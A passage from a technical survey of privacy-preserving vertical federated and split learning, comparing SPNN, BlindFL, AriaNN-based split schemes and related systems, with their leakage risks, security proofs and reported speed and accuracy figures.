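Each company knows its own features and weights, so it could compute its own term of h₁ alone. Only the separate terms need to be hidden from the server. The companies could agree on a table of random numbers R, and the bank could send X_bank·W_bank + R while the retailer sends X_ret·W_ret − R. The server would get the same sum without triples. Secret-sharing the weights adds protection only if they stay shared from one batch to the next, and SPNN does not keep them shared.

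The backward pass also leaks information about the labels, even though the bank never sends them to anyone. For a yes-or-no label and logistic loss, the gradient for h_L is (ŷ − y) times the last layer's weights, where ŷ is the predicted probability of fraud and y is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise. Since ŷ − y is negative for every fraudulent customer and positive for every other one, a curious server could sort the customers into two groups by the direction of their gradients.

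### Why a joint first layer can be more accurate

Unlike separate bottom models, SPNN combines the two companies' features from the first layer on. Suppose fraud is likely when a customer's purchases are large compared with their account balance. A single first-layer unit can subtract the balance from the purchases, and ReLU passes on the result only if it is positive. With separate bottom models, each company must first summarise its own feature, and the top model must recover the comparison from the two summaries.

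If the layers have the same width, the split network is equivalent to a joint network with some first-layer weights fixed at zero. The joint network can therefore represent everything the split one can, and more. This advantage doesn't depend on cryptography, because the split network would compute the same function as SPNN if each bottom model were a single linear layer and the bank added their outputs before applying the activation function.

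Zhou and colleagues tested SPNN on two small data sets, dividing the features equally between two parties. The first has 284,807 card transactions with 28 features, and its network had two hidden layers of 8 units each. The second has 3,672 records of companies that may be in financial distress. Its 83 features become 556 after each category gets its own column, and its network had hidden layers of 400, 16 and 8 units. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. SplitNN refers to computing the bottom models separately, and SecureML refers to Mohassel and Zhang's system, which computes every layer on shares.

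| Method | AUC, fraud | AUC, distress | Seconds per pass, fraud | Seconds per pass, distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext network | 0.8772 | 0.9379 | 0.2152 | 0.0507 |
| SplitNN | 0.8624 | 0.9032 | 0.7427 | 0.4541 |
| SecureML | 0.8558 | 0.9092 | 960.30 | 751.29 |
| SPNN with secret sharing | 0.8637 | 0.9314 | 37.22 | 21.84 |

On the distress data, SPNN closed about four fifths of the gap between SplitNN and the plaintext network. On the fraud data, it beat SplitNN by only 0.0013 AUC, too little to count as evidence that it is better. The scores are averages over five runs, reported without any measure of spread, and AUC on the fraud data varied much more between experiments than between methods. With the same network sizes, Zheng and colleagues reported 0.9270 for plaintext training and 0.9231 for their own method. In a separate privacy test by Zhou and colleagues, SPNN reached 0.9118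 despite training on only a quarter of the transactions instead of 80%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between SPNN and plaintext training to fixed-point rounding. That is doubtful for the fraud data, where the gap is 0.0135, because rounding to 16 binary digits should have little effect. Chance or differences in training seem at least as likely to explain it.

A further test on the fraud data better supports the argument about joint features. When the researchers divided the same features among more parties, SplitNN's accuracy tended to fall, while that of SPNN and SecureML stayed the same, as would be expected if separate bottom models lose information about how the features interact.

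The times are for batches of 5,000 examples on a 100-megabit network. SPNN was 26 times faster than SecureML on the fraud data and 34 times faster on the distress data. The advantage should grow with deeper neural networks, because the extra layers run in plaintext. But SPNN was about 50 times slower than SplitNN, and 173 and 431 times slower than plaintext training on the two datasets. The earlier version by Zheng and colleagues, tested on a local network, was about 70 and 240 times slower than plaintext. The neural networks in these tests are tiny by current standards, and Tan and colleagues later measured far longer times for SPNN on image networks.

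### What the server can learn from h₁

The server receives h₁ in plaintext for every customer. In the fraud network, h₁ is 8 numbers per transaction, computed from 28 features with weights the server does not know, so the server cannot simply solve for the features. It could still learn to recognise patterns if it obtained some examples of features together with their h₁.

Zheng and colleagues tried this with images of handwritten digits, giving two parties half of each image. They assumed that the server had somehow obtained some of the private images and trained a model to reconstruct the others from h₁. As a defence, they added networks on the data holders' side that also try to reconstruct the features during training. The main network then minimises

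L − λ·(d_bank + d_ret),

where L is the ordinary loss, each d is the distance between a party's real and reconstructed features, and λ sets how much the defence counts. The main network is thus rewarded for making reconstruction fail. On the fraud data, a small λ improved accuracy slightly and a large one quickly reduced it. With the defence, the reconstructed digits were harder to recognise, but Zheng and colleagues concede that a viewer could still make a good guess. They consider the attack unrealistic because the server should not have any private images to begin with.

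Zhou and colleagues replaced this defence with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each weight update:

W ← W − (α/2 · gradient + η),

where α is the learning rate and η is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance α. With the learning rate of 0.001 from their accuracy tests on the fraud data, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.03. A gradient would have to exceed about 60 to outweigh it in a single step. Over many steps the noise partly cancels out, while a consistent gradient adds up. The better-known alternative is differentially private training, which also adds noise but comes with a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result. Zhou and colleagues decided against it because it can reduce accuracy considerably.

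They tested SGLD with a property attack, in which the attacker tries to learn from the hidden features whether each transaction's amount was above or below the median. They used half of the data for a shadow model, a copy of the network whose training data the attacker knows. The attacker used labelled examples to learn how the hidden features relate to the amount.

| Training method | AUC on fraud detection | AUC of the attack |
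|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 0.9118 | 0.8223 |
| SGLD | 0.9313 | 0.5951 |

Without noise, the server could infer the amount fairly well. SGLD made the attack only slightly better than guessing and also improved fraud detection, perhaps because the noise prevented overfitting.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The experiment tested only one property of one data set, and its attack model was a logistic regression, which can only compare a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. A more flexible model might recover the amount from the same inputs. SGLD also adds noise to the weights during training, not to h₁, so the server still receives an exact linear function of the features. If the server obtained examples computed with the current weights, it could fit an attack to those weights regardless of the noise added during training.

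### Encryption instead of sharing

SPNN also has a version that uses homomorphic encryption. The server creates a public key for encrypting and a secret key for decrypting, and gives the public key to both companies. The bank computes X_bank·W_bank, encrypts it and sends it to the retailer. The retailer encrypts X_ret·W_ret, adds it to the bank's numbers without decrypting them and sends the total to the server, which decrypts it to get h₁.

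The server again learns only the sum, as long as nobody colludes. If the retailer passed on the bank's encrypted numbers separately, the server could read the bank's contribution.

The secret-sharing and encrypted versions give the same AUC, so the choice between them depends on network bandwidth. Secret sharing avoids slow encryption but sends more data. Zhou and colleagues found that it was much faster at high bandwidth but slowed sharply as bandwidth fell, while the encrypted version's time hardly changed. On the distress data at 100 kilobits per second, the encrypted version was faster, though companies with a good connection would rarely see such a low speed.

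### The label leak from a company's own weights

In both versions of SPNN, the retailer keeps W_ret in plaintext and can compute X_ret·W_ret for any customer. *BLINDFL* (Fu, Xue et al., 2022) argues that this alone reveals the labels, because training adjusts W_ret so that the retailer's term helps predict the labels. In logistic regression, the two parties' terms add up to the score that decides the prediction, so the retailer's term is a rough prediction by itself.

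The leak appeared in ordinary split training. The retailer held no labels and mounted no attack, yet its term alone reached a test AUC of about 0.9 on the data set w8a, only 0.06 below the full model.

Gradients leaked even more. Fu and colleagues trained a larger model in which the party without labels received the gradients for its own part. Examples with opposite labels tend to have gradients that point in opposite directions, so comparing these directions between examples revealed the labels of almost the entire training set, no matter how many layers lay between that party's outputs and the loss. SPNN sends dh₁ to the retailer in plaintext, so it should have the same weakness, and noise in the weight updates would do little to prevent the leak.

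The activations can also leak information from the retailer to the bank. If the bank sees X_ret·W_ret, it can tell which customers are similar in the retailer's data, since customers with similar features have similar rows in this matrix product.

From this analysis, Fu and colleagues derived a list of values that each company must not see. For a first layer on numerical features, it comes to:

| Value | Retailer | Bank |
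|---|---|---|
| The sum h₁ and its gradient dh₁ | Must not see | May see |
| The separate terms X_ret·W_ret and X_bank·W_bank | Must not see | Must not see |
| The weights W_ret and W_bank | Must not see | Must not see |
| The gradient for W_ret | Must not see | Must not see |
| The gradient for W_bank | Must not see | May see |

The restrictions on the retailer protect the labels, because even the signs of the retailer's own weights would show it which of its features point towards fraud. The bank may see h₁ because BlindFL has no separate server and the bank runs all the later layers itself. But since the bank sees h₁, it must not know its own weights, or it could subtract X_bank·W_bank from h₁ and obtain the retailer's term.

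### How BlindFL computes the layer

In BlindFL, each company keeps its own features in plaintext, but the weights are permanently split between the companies. The retailer's weights, W_ret, are the sum of U_ret, which the retailer holds, and V_ret, which the bank holds. The bank's weights, W_bank, are the sum of U_bank, which the bank holds, and V_bank, which the retailer holds. Each company also gets an encrypted copy of the piece of its own weights that the other company holds. For instance, the retailer has V_ret encrypted under the bank's key.

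To compute its term, the retailer multiplies X_ret by U_ret in plaintext and by V_ret under encryption. The encrypted multiplication is possible because the retailer knows X_ret, and additive homomorphic encryption allows multiplying an encrypted number by a known one. The companies then turn the encrypted product into shares with the same masking step used to make triples by homomorphic encryption. The retailer subtracts a random number from the product and keeps that number as its share, and the bank decrypts the result to get its own share.

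Suppose one customer has one feature at each company. The retailer's feature is 3 and its weight is 5, split into shares 7 and −2. The bank's feature is 2 and its weight is 4, split into shares 1 and 3. The correct result is 3·5 + 2·4 = 23.

| Step | Retailer | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies its feature by its own piece of the weight | 3 · 7 = 21 | 2 · 1 = 2 |
| Multiplies its feature by the encrypted piece | 3 · (−2) = −6, unreadable to the retailer | 2 · 3 = 6, unreadable to the bank |
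| Draws and keeps a random number | 10 | 4 |
| Decrypts the other company's masked product | 6 − 4 = 2 | −6 − 10 = −16 |
| Adds up its readable numbers | 21 + 10 + 2 = 33 | 2 + 4 − 16 = −10 |

The retailer sends 33 to the bank, which adds −10 and gets 23. The random numbers cancel out, so the masking doesn't reduce accuracy.

In the backward pass, the bank encrypts dh₁ and sends it to the retailer. The retailer computes the gradient for W_ret, X_retᵀ·dh₁, under encryption, and the companies convert it into shares in the same way. Each company multiplies its share by the learning rate and subtracts the result from its own piece of W_ret. The bank then sends the retailer a new encrypted copy of V_ret for the next batch.

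The gradient must be split as well as the weights. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues split the weights at the start but let the retailer see the gradient for W_ret and apply the whole update to U_ret. The retailer could still predict the labels from X_ret·U_ret, because every update to W_ret went into U_ret while V_ret stayed fixed. Making V_ret larger hardly helped. With the full protocol, predictions from X_ret·U_ret were no better than guessing.

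To convert shares back into an encrypted value, one company encrypts its share and sends it to the other, which adds its own share under encryption. The second company then holds an encryption of the full value that only the first can decrypt. BlindFL needs this conversion in a stricter variant, where the later layers also run on shares so that the bank never sees h₁ or dh₁.

### How far the security proof reaches

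Fu and colleagues prove that in each pass a semi-honest company learns nothing beyond its permitted outputs. In the standard version, the bank's permitted outputs include h₁, for which they prove only the weaker result that infinitely many feature tables X_ret are consistent with what the bank sees. The proof relies partly on the fact that, for any invertible matrix M, the features X_ret·M⁻¹ and the weights M·W_ret give the same product as X_ret and W_ret. This would also be true if the bank saw X_ret·W_ret directly, which they list as something it must not see, so having infinitely many possible inputs does not rule out a leak.

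The protocol also appears to let the bank learn something that depends only on the retailer's data. The bank knows the gradient for its own weights and applies the whole update to U_bank, so V_bank never changes. By subtracting X_bank·U_bank from h₁, the bank is left with

X_ret·W_ret + X_bank·V_bank.

For a given customer, the second term is the same in every pass through the data. If the bank subtracts its result for the first pass from its result for the tenth, that term cancels, leaving the customer's retail features multiplied by the change in W_ret. Customers with similar retail features would get similar values, which is the kind of leak that Fu and colleagues set out to prevent. The stricter variant avoids this because the bank never sees h₁.

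### Sparse and categorical features

BlindFL's other advantage over full secret sharing is that it can skip zeros in the data, because it leaves the features in plaintext. Business data often have a huge number of columns, only a few of which are nonzero for any one customer. Full secret sharing turns every zero into two random-looking numbers, and the parties have to process all of them, because skipping any would reveal where the zeros are.

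*When Homomorphic Encryption Marries Secret Sharing* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) had already dealt with this problem for logistic regression. Its system, CAESAR, splits the weights between two companies and uses encryption to multiply them by features that stay with their owner. On an Ant risk-control data set with about a million examples and 100,000 features, one pass took 7.72 hours over a 10-megabit connection, compared with 1,005 hours for SecureML.

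BlindFL extends the approach to the first layer of neural networks and adds support for categorical inputs, such as a customer's city or favourite brand. Networks usually represent a category with an embedding table, which has one row of adjustable numbers for each possible value. The program looks up the row for the customer's value and passes it to the rest of the network. This lookup fails if the row number is secret-shared, because neither party knows which row to fetch.

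In BlindFL, the retailer knows its customers' categories, so it can look up the embedding rows itself. The companies split the embedding table as they split the weights, and the retailer also holds an encrypted copy of the bank's piece. It fetches the same row from both pieces, and the companies convert the result into shares. They then multiply the shared rows by the shared weights, as they do for numerical features. The gradients for the embedding rows stay encrypted until the companies convert them into shares and update the table. BlindFL hides even the bank's own embedding table from the bank, because the table's gradients would help it work out W_bank.

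### BlindFL's measured speed and accuracy

Fu and colleagues compared BlindFL with SecureML on two 96-core machines with a 10-gigabit connection. They timed only the matrix products, in batches of 128 examples. They tested SecureML both with triples generated by the two parties themselves and with triples from a trusted third party.

| Data set | Features (average nonzero) | BlindFL, seconds | SecureML, seconds | SecureML with third party, seconds |
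|---|---|---|---|---|
| higgs | 28 (28) | 0.066 | 0.178 | 0.002 |
| w8a | 300 (12) | 0.021 | 1.214 | 0.016 |
| news20 | 62,000 (80) | 1.817 | over 1,800 | 0.364 |
| avazu-app | 1 million (14) | 0.038 | out of memory | 4.727 |
| Industrial advertising data | 10 million (12) | 0.034 | out of memory | 47.083 |

When SecureML had no third party, BlindFL was faster on every data set, from 2.7 times on the dense higgs data to 58 times on w8a and far more on news20. With a third party, SecureML was faster except on the two data sets with a million or more features, where BlindFL was 124 and about 1,400 times faster. Fu and colleagues argue that companies do not have such a third party in practice. If they are right, the last column is only of theoretical interest, but other designs in this field rely on an independent dealer.

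BlindFL is slow on dense inputs with a wide first layer. In a test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, each party held half of every picture. One batch took 16.7 seconds with BlindFL, 38.9 with SecureML and 0.006 with SecureML plus a third party. BlindFL would therefore take more than two hours for one pass through the 60,000 training pictures.

The running time depends almost entirely on the width of the first layer. On the connect-4 data set, widening it from 32 to 256 units made training 8.06 times slower and raised accuracy from 79.8% to 82.3%. Going from three layers to six added only 2% to the time, because the extra layers run in plaintext. A designer can therefore add layers with little slowdown but has to keep the first layer narrow.

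As for accuracy, BlindFL's training curves followed those of a plaintext model trained on the pooled features, and its test scores were comparable. It also did better than a model that the label holder trained alone. These results cover five kinds of model, from logistic regression to recommendation networks, mostly on tables of data. They are what the protocol would lead one to expect, because it computes the same first layer as pooled training apart from rounding. Fu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses BlindFL in several products. (*BLINDFL* should not be confused with *BlindFL* (2025), which describes a different system that applies fully homomorphic encryption to federated learning.)

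### Plaintext first layers with a shared top model

Jin, Rachuri and colleagues (2026), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning*, reverse this arrangement by letting each company run its bottom model in plaintext while three servers compute the later layers on shares. This makes it practical to use large bottom models, such as the 18-layer image network ResNet-18, that would be too slow to train entirely on shares.

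Jin and colleagues also address the risk that a finished model reveals whether a particular person was in its training data, which can happen even if nobody saw the activations during training. Fu and colleagues had dismissed such attacks on BlindFL because no party ever holds the first layer in plaintext. Jin and colleagues' threat model also includes outsiders who only query the finished model, and secret-sharing the weights does not stop them. Their servers therefore add noise before releasing anything, with a differential privacy guarantee.

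The noise makes the bottom models harder to train. A company needs a separate gradient for each example to apply the chain rule, but the servers release only a noisy gradient for the whole batch. In the simpler version of the protocol, the companies use pretrained bottom models and leave them unchanged. In the other version, they estimate each example's gradient from the noisy release and use the estimates to update their own layers. Because they work only from data that already satisfy the guarantee, the estimates reveal nothing further about the other companies' data.

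## Secret-sharing the layers that run on outside servers

Keeping the first layers in plaintext and secret-sharing the later ones also suits a single data owner, such as a bank that has all the data it needs but wants to rent computing power. The bank runs the first few layers itself, and two servers that do not collude compute the rest without seeing the activations.

Unlike in the first-layer designs, the servers here have to compute ReLUs on hidden values. *Make Split, not Hijack* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2024) proposed using function secret sharing for this. Its protocol comes from *AriaNN* (Ryffel, Tholoniat and colleagues, 2020), a system that trains a whole network on shares and was designed for cases such as a hospital working with an AI company.

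### How function secret sharing computes a ReLU

Ordinary secret sharing hides the input to a public function. Function secret sharing hides the function and makes the input public. A dealer splits a function f into two keys, k_A for server A and k_B for server B. Either server can evaluate its own key on any public number x without exchanging messages, and the results satisfy

Eval(k_A, x) + Eval(k_B, x) = f(x) modulo 2^n,

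where n is the length of the numbers in bits. One key alone reveals nothing about f.

For ReLU, the servers must test whether an activation y is positive. The dealer draws a random mask α and makes keys for the function that returns 1 if x ≤ α and 0 otherwise. The servers receive only x = y + α, which looks random. Apart from a rare error, x ≤ α exactly when y ≤ 0, so evaluating the keys at x gives the servers shares of the answer.

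Suppose the activation is 5, the modulus is 256 and the mask is 100. The client sends 105 to both servers, which already hold shares of the mask.

| Value | Server A | Server B | Sum modulo 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask α | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Activation y, from x = 105 | 105 − 30 = 75 | −70 = 186 | 5 |
| Key evaluated at 105 (1 if y ≤ 0) | 170 | 86 | 0 |
| One minus the line above | 87 | 170 | 1 |
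| ReLU(y), the product of y and the line above | 140 | 121 | 5 |

The last line requires a multiplication triple. With an activation of −5 and a mask of 40, the servers would see 35, the key outputs would add up to 1, and the ReLU output would be 0. Deeper in the network, where the servers hold y only as shares, each server adds its share of α to its share of y, and they exchange the results to obtain x.

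The keys compare x with α one binary digit at a time, from the left. The first digit where they differ decides the comparison. If α is 101 and x is 100, they first differ at the third digit, where x has the 0, so x is smaller. If x is 110 instead, they first differ at the second digit, where x has the 1, so x is larger.

Neither server may learn the digit at which x first differs from α. Each server starts with its own random seed and, at every digit, uses a pseudorandom generator to expand it into a longer random-looking string. The digit of x determines which half of the string the server keeps, and a control bit determines whether it applies a correction stored in its key. The dealer knows both seeds, so it can choose corrections that keep the servers' states unrelated while x agrees with α and make them identical after the first difference.

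At every digit, server A adds a number derived from its state, and server B subtracts a number derived from its own. These numbers cancel except at the first digit where x differs from α. A further correction makes them add up to α's digit there, which is 1 if x is smaller and 0 if x is larger. A final correction adds 1 if x and α are equal. Each server's state looks random at every digit, so the server learns nothing from following the digits.

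### Few messages, large keys

A ReLU takes two rounds in this design, one for the comparison and one for the multiplication, and each server sends three 4-byte numbers. Ryffel and colleagues count ten rounds for FALCON, a three-party system. For max pooling, they compare all pairs in a window at once, which takes three rounds regardless of window size. For windows of four values, they prefer a knockout arrangement, which needs one more round but only about a quarter of the computation.

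Using fewer communication rounds matters most for small neural networks on slow connections. With a delay of 70 milliseconds, a prediction by the small image network LeNet took 0.143 seconds with AriaNN and 3.06 seconds with FALCON. For the much larger VGG16 on small colour photographs, AriaNN was slower, at 1.99 seconds against FALCON's 1.27. Computation took up 88% of AriaNN's time there, so reducing the number of rounds could not help much.

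The keys are much bigger than the messages. With 32-bit numbers and 128-bit seeds, the key formula gives a key size of 808 bytes per server for each comparison. A prediction by the image network ResNet18 used 148 MB of online traffic and 3,254 MB of prepared material. Ryffel and colleagues stored this material in memory, so they could process only eight images at a time on a machine with 64 GB.

The comparison also fails when y + α wraps around the modulus. In the example with y = 5, a mask of 253 would give x = 2, and the servers would treat the activation as negative. The probability of this is |y|/2^n, or 5 in 256 here. Ryffel and colleagues measured one failure in 4 million comparisons for a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. At about 10,000 comparisons per image, that is one failure in every 400 images.

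This made no visible difference to predictions. In training, the same network reached 98.3% on handwritten digits, compared with 99.0% in plaintext, and its accuracy began to fall after about three passes through the data. Fixed-point training without secret sharing also reached 99.0%, so the failed comparisons are the suspected cause. LeNet's accuracy did not decline in this way.

### Who makes the keys

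Whoever makes the keys knows α and could subtract it from x to read the activation. AriaNN therefore relies on a trusted dealer that colludes with neither server. The dealer works before the computation starts and does not need to know which network the servers will run. The servers can check for badly made keys by opening a random selection and using only the rest, but this check cannot detect a dealer that secretly passes the masks to one of the servers.

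Khan and colleagues say that the KeyGen algorithm creates a key for each server, but they do not say who runs it. Their code builds on AriaNN and on PySyft, a library for private machine learning. In OpenMined's *Encrypted Training with PyTorch + PySyft*, a separate worker called the "crypto provider" supplies the cryptographic material. Khan and colleagues' scheme therefore probably needs a third independent party besides the two servers.

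The servers can avoid needing a trusted dealer by generating the keys together with a slower protocol. *FssNN* (2023) describes a two-party training system without one. If one client owns all the data, it could also make the keys itself, since it already knows the data they protect, but it would then have to upload all of them.

### A training step in Make Split, not Hijack

The first of the two split schemes uses a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The client runs the convolutional layers, with their ReLUs and pooling, in plaintext. The servers run the fully connected layers and two more ReLUs. For each batch of 128 images:

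1. The client computes the activations, adds the mask and sends the result to both servers. It also provides the labels.
2. The servers compute the fully connected layers with multiplication triples and the ReLUs with function keys. Each ends up with a share of the prediction.
3. They compute the loss on shares, work backwards through their layers and update their shares of the weights.
4. Each server sends the client its share of the gradient for the activations. The client adds the shares and updates its own layers in plaintext.

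The scheme's weak point is the privacy of the labels. Khan and colleagues describe the labels as secret-shared during the loss calculation, but also state that the servers must have access to the true labels and the predictions. A bank that used the scheme to detect fraud would therefore reveal to both servers which customers had committed it.

### Moving the labels back to the client

To keep the labels private, *Split Happens* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2025) introduces a U-shaped version of the scheme, called SplitHappens. The first half of the step is the same, but the servers stop before the output layer and each sends the client its share of the last hidden result. The client adds the shares, computes the prediction and compares it with the labels, which it never gives to the servers in readable form. It then sends back hidden gradients, and the servers continue the backward pass as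 before.

The client must hide these gradients as carefully as the activations, because they can reveal information about the correct labels. The description is imprecise here too, since the training algorithm doesn't mention masking the gradients before the client sends them, but the security proof assumes that the client has masked them.

The client's last layer seems to be very small. On handwritten digits, the servers send the client about 166 bytes per image, roughly enough for two 8-byte shares of each of ten numbers, one number per digit.

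### Whether the masks are fresh

The protection is strong if the client uses each mask only once. Every x is then uniformly random and the keys look random, so a single server could have simulated everything it received. Ryffel and colleagues prove this for AriaNN, whose key-generation algorithm begins by drawing a new α.

As written, the algorithms for both split schemes add a mask α to every batch, but no step draws a new one. As with multiplication triples, reusing a mask would reveal the difference between the values it hides. Over a whole image, the difference could show the outlines of both images.

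The proof for SplitHappens also uses the symbol α for the mask on the gradients. If this were the same mask and the gradients had the same shape as the activations, the server could subtract one message from the other to get the activations minus the gradients. Since gradients are usually much smaller than activations, this would reveal the activations almost exactly.

The code may well be safe, because it inherits AriaNN's key generation. Khan and colleagues' pictures of masked activations look like noise, but any one picture would look just as random if the mask were reused, so the pictures cannot show whether the code reuses masks.

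The SplitHappens proof against label inference also has a gap. SplitHappens argues that a sufficiently large mask always makes the masked gradient bigger than anything the server can compare it with. This is false in modular arithmetic, because the sum of the gradient and the mask can wrap around to a small number. The gradients are safe only if the mask is uniformly random and the client uses it once.

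The proof in *Make Split, not Hijack* concerns feature-space hijacking, in which a malicious server sends false gradients to steer the client's layers. But the proof assumes a semi-honest server, which by definition would not send false gradients. Its argument is also that a server cannot guess the hidden function from its key, although one server could still distort the gradient by changing its own share. Hiding the activations does make the attack harder, because the server needs them to steer the client towards a chosen result. Neither paper measures how well an actual attack works against the masked values.

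### Time, traffic and accuracy

Khan and colleagues compared both split schemes with AriaNN, which runs every layer on shares, and with plaintext U-shaped split learning. Each run made ten passes through the data on a desktop computer. The table gives results for the network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

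| Data and scheme | Training, minutes | Training traffic, MB | Test traffic, MB | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: AriaNN | 1,190.59 | 3,864.90 | 1,253.01 | 97.01% |
| MNIST: Make Split | 161.49 | 1,335.66 | 204.85 | 97.09% |
| MNIST: SplitHappens | 171.28 | 1,433.59 | 205.12 | 97.21% |
| MNIST: plaintext U-shaped | 1.44 | 692.44 | 106.79 | 99.30% |
| CIFAR: AriaNN | 2,234.23 | 9,483.29 | 3,757.80 | 65.57% |
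| CIFAR: Make Split | 450.02 | 2,133.96 | 3,757.79 | 45.46% |
| CIFAR: SplitHappens | 569.82 | 2,216.80 | 3,758.09 | 45.78% |
| CIFAR: plaintext U-shaped | 1.20 | 578.47 | 106.82 | 65.79% |
| Fashion-MNIST: AriaNN | 1,814.74 | 3,864.76 | 1,253.01 | 74.44% |
| Fashion-MNIST: Make Split | 354.50 | 2,560.68 | 1,253.01 | 77.29% |
| Fashion-MNIST: SplitHappens | 362.36 | 2,660.10 | 1,253.30 | 79.23% |
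| Fashion-MNIST: plaintext U-shaped | 1.53 | 694.17 | 106.82 | 89.65% |

On MNIST, SplitHappens trained seven times faster than AriaNN with similar accuracy, but 119 times slower than plaintext split learning. On CIFAR, it was about four times faster than AriaNN and 475 times slower than plaintext.

The small difference in time between the two split schemes on MNIST means little. In the 2024 paper, Khan and colleagues listed the best three of ten runs for each method. The later table combines the average accuracy of those three runs with the time of the fastest one. The three Make Split runs averaged 191 minutes and the AriaNN runs averaged 1,250, so splitting made training about 6.5 times faster.

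The times also exclude the delays of a real network. Make Split's forward pass needs six communication rounds for each batch to compute its two matrix products and two ReLUs. With a 70-millisecond round trip, these rounds would add about 33 minutes over the 4,680 batches, and the backward pass would add more.

### What the traffic figures leave out

Almost all the traffic in these figures is data the client sends. In plaintext split learning on MNIST, the client sent about 1,070 bytes per image, enough for 256 four-byte activations and a label. With Make Split, it sent about 2,220 bytes per image, enough for two shares of each number.

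The servers' traffic in Make Split came to 3.57 MB for the whole run, or about 760 bytes per batch. That is too little even for the gradients the servers have to return to the client, which would take 131 KB per batch (256 numbers for each of 128 images).

The total in the table is also too small to include the messages between the servers. Ryffel and colleagues measured 0.28 MB of online traffic per image for predictions with a network of the same structure. At that rate, the forward passes of AriaNN's training run would need about 168 GB, more than 40 times that total. The split schemes should need much less, because their servers run fewer layers, but Khan and colleagues give no figure.

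The totals also leave out the keys, which Khan and colleagues report separately as 10.57 MB per batch for AriaNN and 0.12 MB for Make Split. If these per-batch figures are taken literally, the keys would add 49 GB to AriaNN's training run and 0.56 GB to Make Split's.

However, these figures are probably for single images. At 808 bytes per comparison, 0.12 MB covers only 148 comparisons, barely more than one for each image in a batch, while 10.57 MB is close to what one image's roughly 10,000 comparisons would need. If the figures are per image, the prepared material for the whole run comes to about 6.3 TB for AriaNN and 72 GB for Make Split.

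Counting everything would therefore make the split schemes compare better with AriaNN, because the prepared material shrinks by a factor of 88 and the reported traffic by only 2.9. They would compare far worse with plaintext training. In the table, SplitHappens has roughly twice the traffic of plaintext split learning on MNIST, but the keys alone could be a hundred times as large as that traffic.

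### The accuracy drop on CIFAR

Both split schemes lose about 20 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR, and this drop appears only when plaintext and shared layers are combined. AriaNN uses the same function secret sharing on more layers and loses less than one point compared with plaintext. This counts against Khan and colleagues' explanation that private models do worse on more complex data. Splitting the network alone doesn't explain the drop either, since the plaintext U-shaped version reached 65.79%.

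A second network with an extra fully connected layer showed the same pattern, with 63.57% for AriaNN, 44.24% for Make Split and 44.07% for SplitHappens. The position of the last layer makes almost no difference, so the fault is most likely at the cut between the client's layers and the servers' layers.

Usable gradients may not be reaching the client, in which case its convolutional layers would learn little. This would hardly affect accuracy on MNIST, where Ryffel and colleagues reached 98.2% in plaintext with a network that has no convolutional layers. Accuracy on colour photographs depends much more on good early layers. A run with the client's layers frozen would test this explanation. If it also ended near 45%, the lack of usable gradients would be the likely cause.

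The test procedure may also have lowered the CIFAR accuracies. On MNIST, the split schemes reduced test traffic by about five sixths, as expected when the client sends activations instead of whole images. On CIFAR, they did not reduce test traffic at all, apparently because the client sent shares of the complete images and the servers ran every layer on shares. If so, the CIFAR accuracies do not come from the split arrangement that the paper describes. However, running a trained network on shares should not by itself lower accuracy by 20 points. When Ryffel and colleagues did this with AlexNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at 70.3%.

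On Fashion-MNIST, AriaNN itself fell about 15 points below plaintext and did worse than both split schemes, which suggests a more general instability. Until someone finds the cause, the MNIST result is weak evidence that the method preserves accuracy on harder tasks.

### Sharing part of the later layers for predictions

Fenaux and colleagues use the same placement to make predictions with a model that the parties have already trained. In their example, a customer has cards from several banks, and each bank knows only the transactions made with its own card. Each bank runs a transformer in plaintext on its part of the customer's history to get an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises that part. Two computing parties then run the later layers, called the head, on additive shares. They use the MPC library CrypTen, without function secret sharing.

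On synthetic card data divided among three banks, running the smallest model entirely under MPC on a local network took 13,880 seconds (almost four hours) for a single customer. When only the head was secret-shared, a batch of 64 customers took 0.45 seconds.

The advantage shrinks as the head grows. The largest head took 15 seconds per batch locally and 139 seconds over a slower connection with a 40-millisecond round trip. Fenaux and colleagues therefore divide the head again. Each bank produces a public and a private embedding. A large part of the head processes the public embeddings in plaintext, a small part processes the private ones on shares, and a final shared layer combines the two results.

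| Method | Largest model, slower connection | Traffic per batch | Best fraud accuracy, any model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head on shares | 139.44 s | 1,732 MB | 74.17% |
| Small part of the head on shares | 3.14 s | 19 MB | 76.67% |

The model run entirely under MPC was more accurate than either, at 86.88%. The accuracy loss comes from dividing a customer's history across banks. A single transformer can relate any two of the customer's transactions, but each bank's transformer processes only the transactions at that bank.

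The public embeddings have no cryptographic protection. During training, a second network predicts which bank produced each embedding, and the banks' transformers are trained to make its predictions less accurate. By the end, it was correct 31.1% of the time, slightly below the 33.3% expected by chance. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that the embeddings reveal nothing about the source bank's data.

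That conclusion goes too far because the experiment assigned each transaction to a bank at random. The banks' data therefore had no systematic differences for the second network to find. An embedding could hide which bank it came from and still reveal how much the customer spent. An attack that tries to recover the transactions themselves would be a more direct test.

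## Choosing which layers of another party's model to share

VMask protects the bank's labels by secret-sharing chosen layers of the retailer's bottom model. The retailer still sees the inputs and outputs of every layer, but not the weights of the shared ones. Tan and colleagues released VMask in July 2025 and later published it in an issue of *Frontiers of Computer Science* dated 2027.

### The model completion attack

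VMask defends against an attack from *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which is by a different team from BlindFL's. After joint training, the retailer has a bottom model that helps to predict fraud but no top model to finish the prediction. It therefore adds a few randomly initialized output layers, called an inference head, and fine-tunes them together with the bottom model on a few customers whose labels it knows. The completed model can predict the label of any customer whose features the retailer has, including customers not in the training data.

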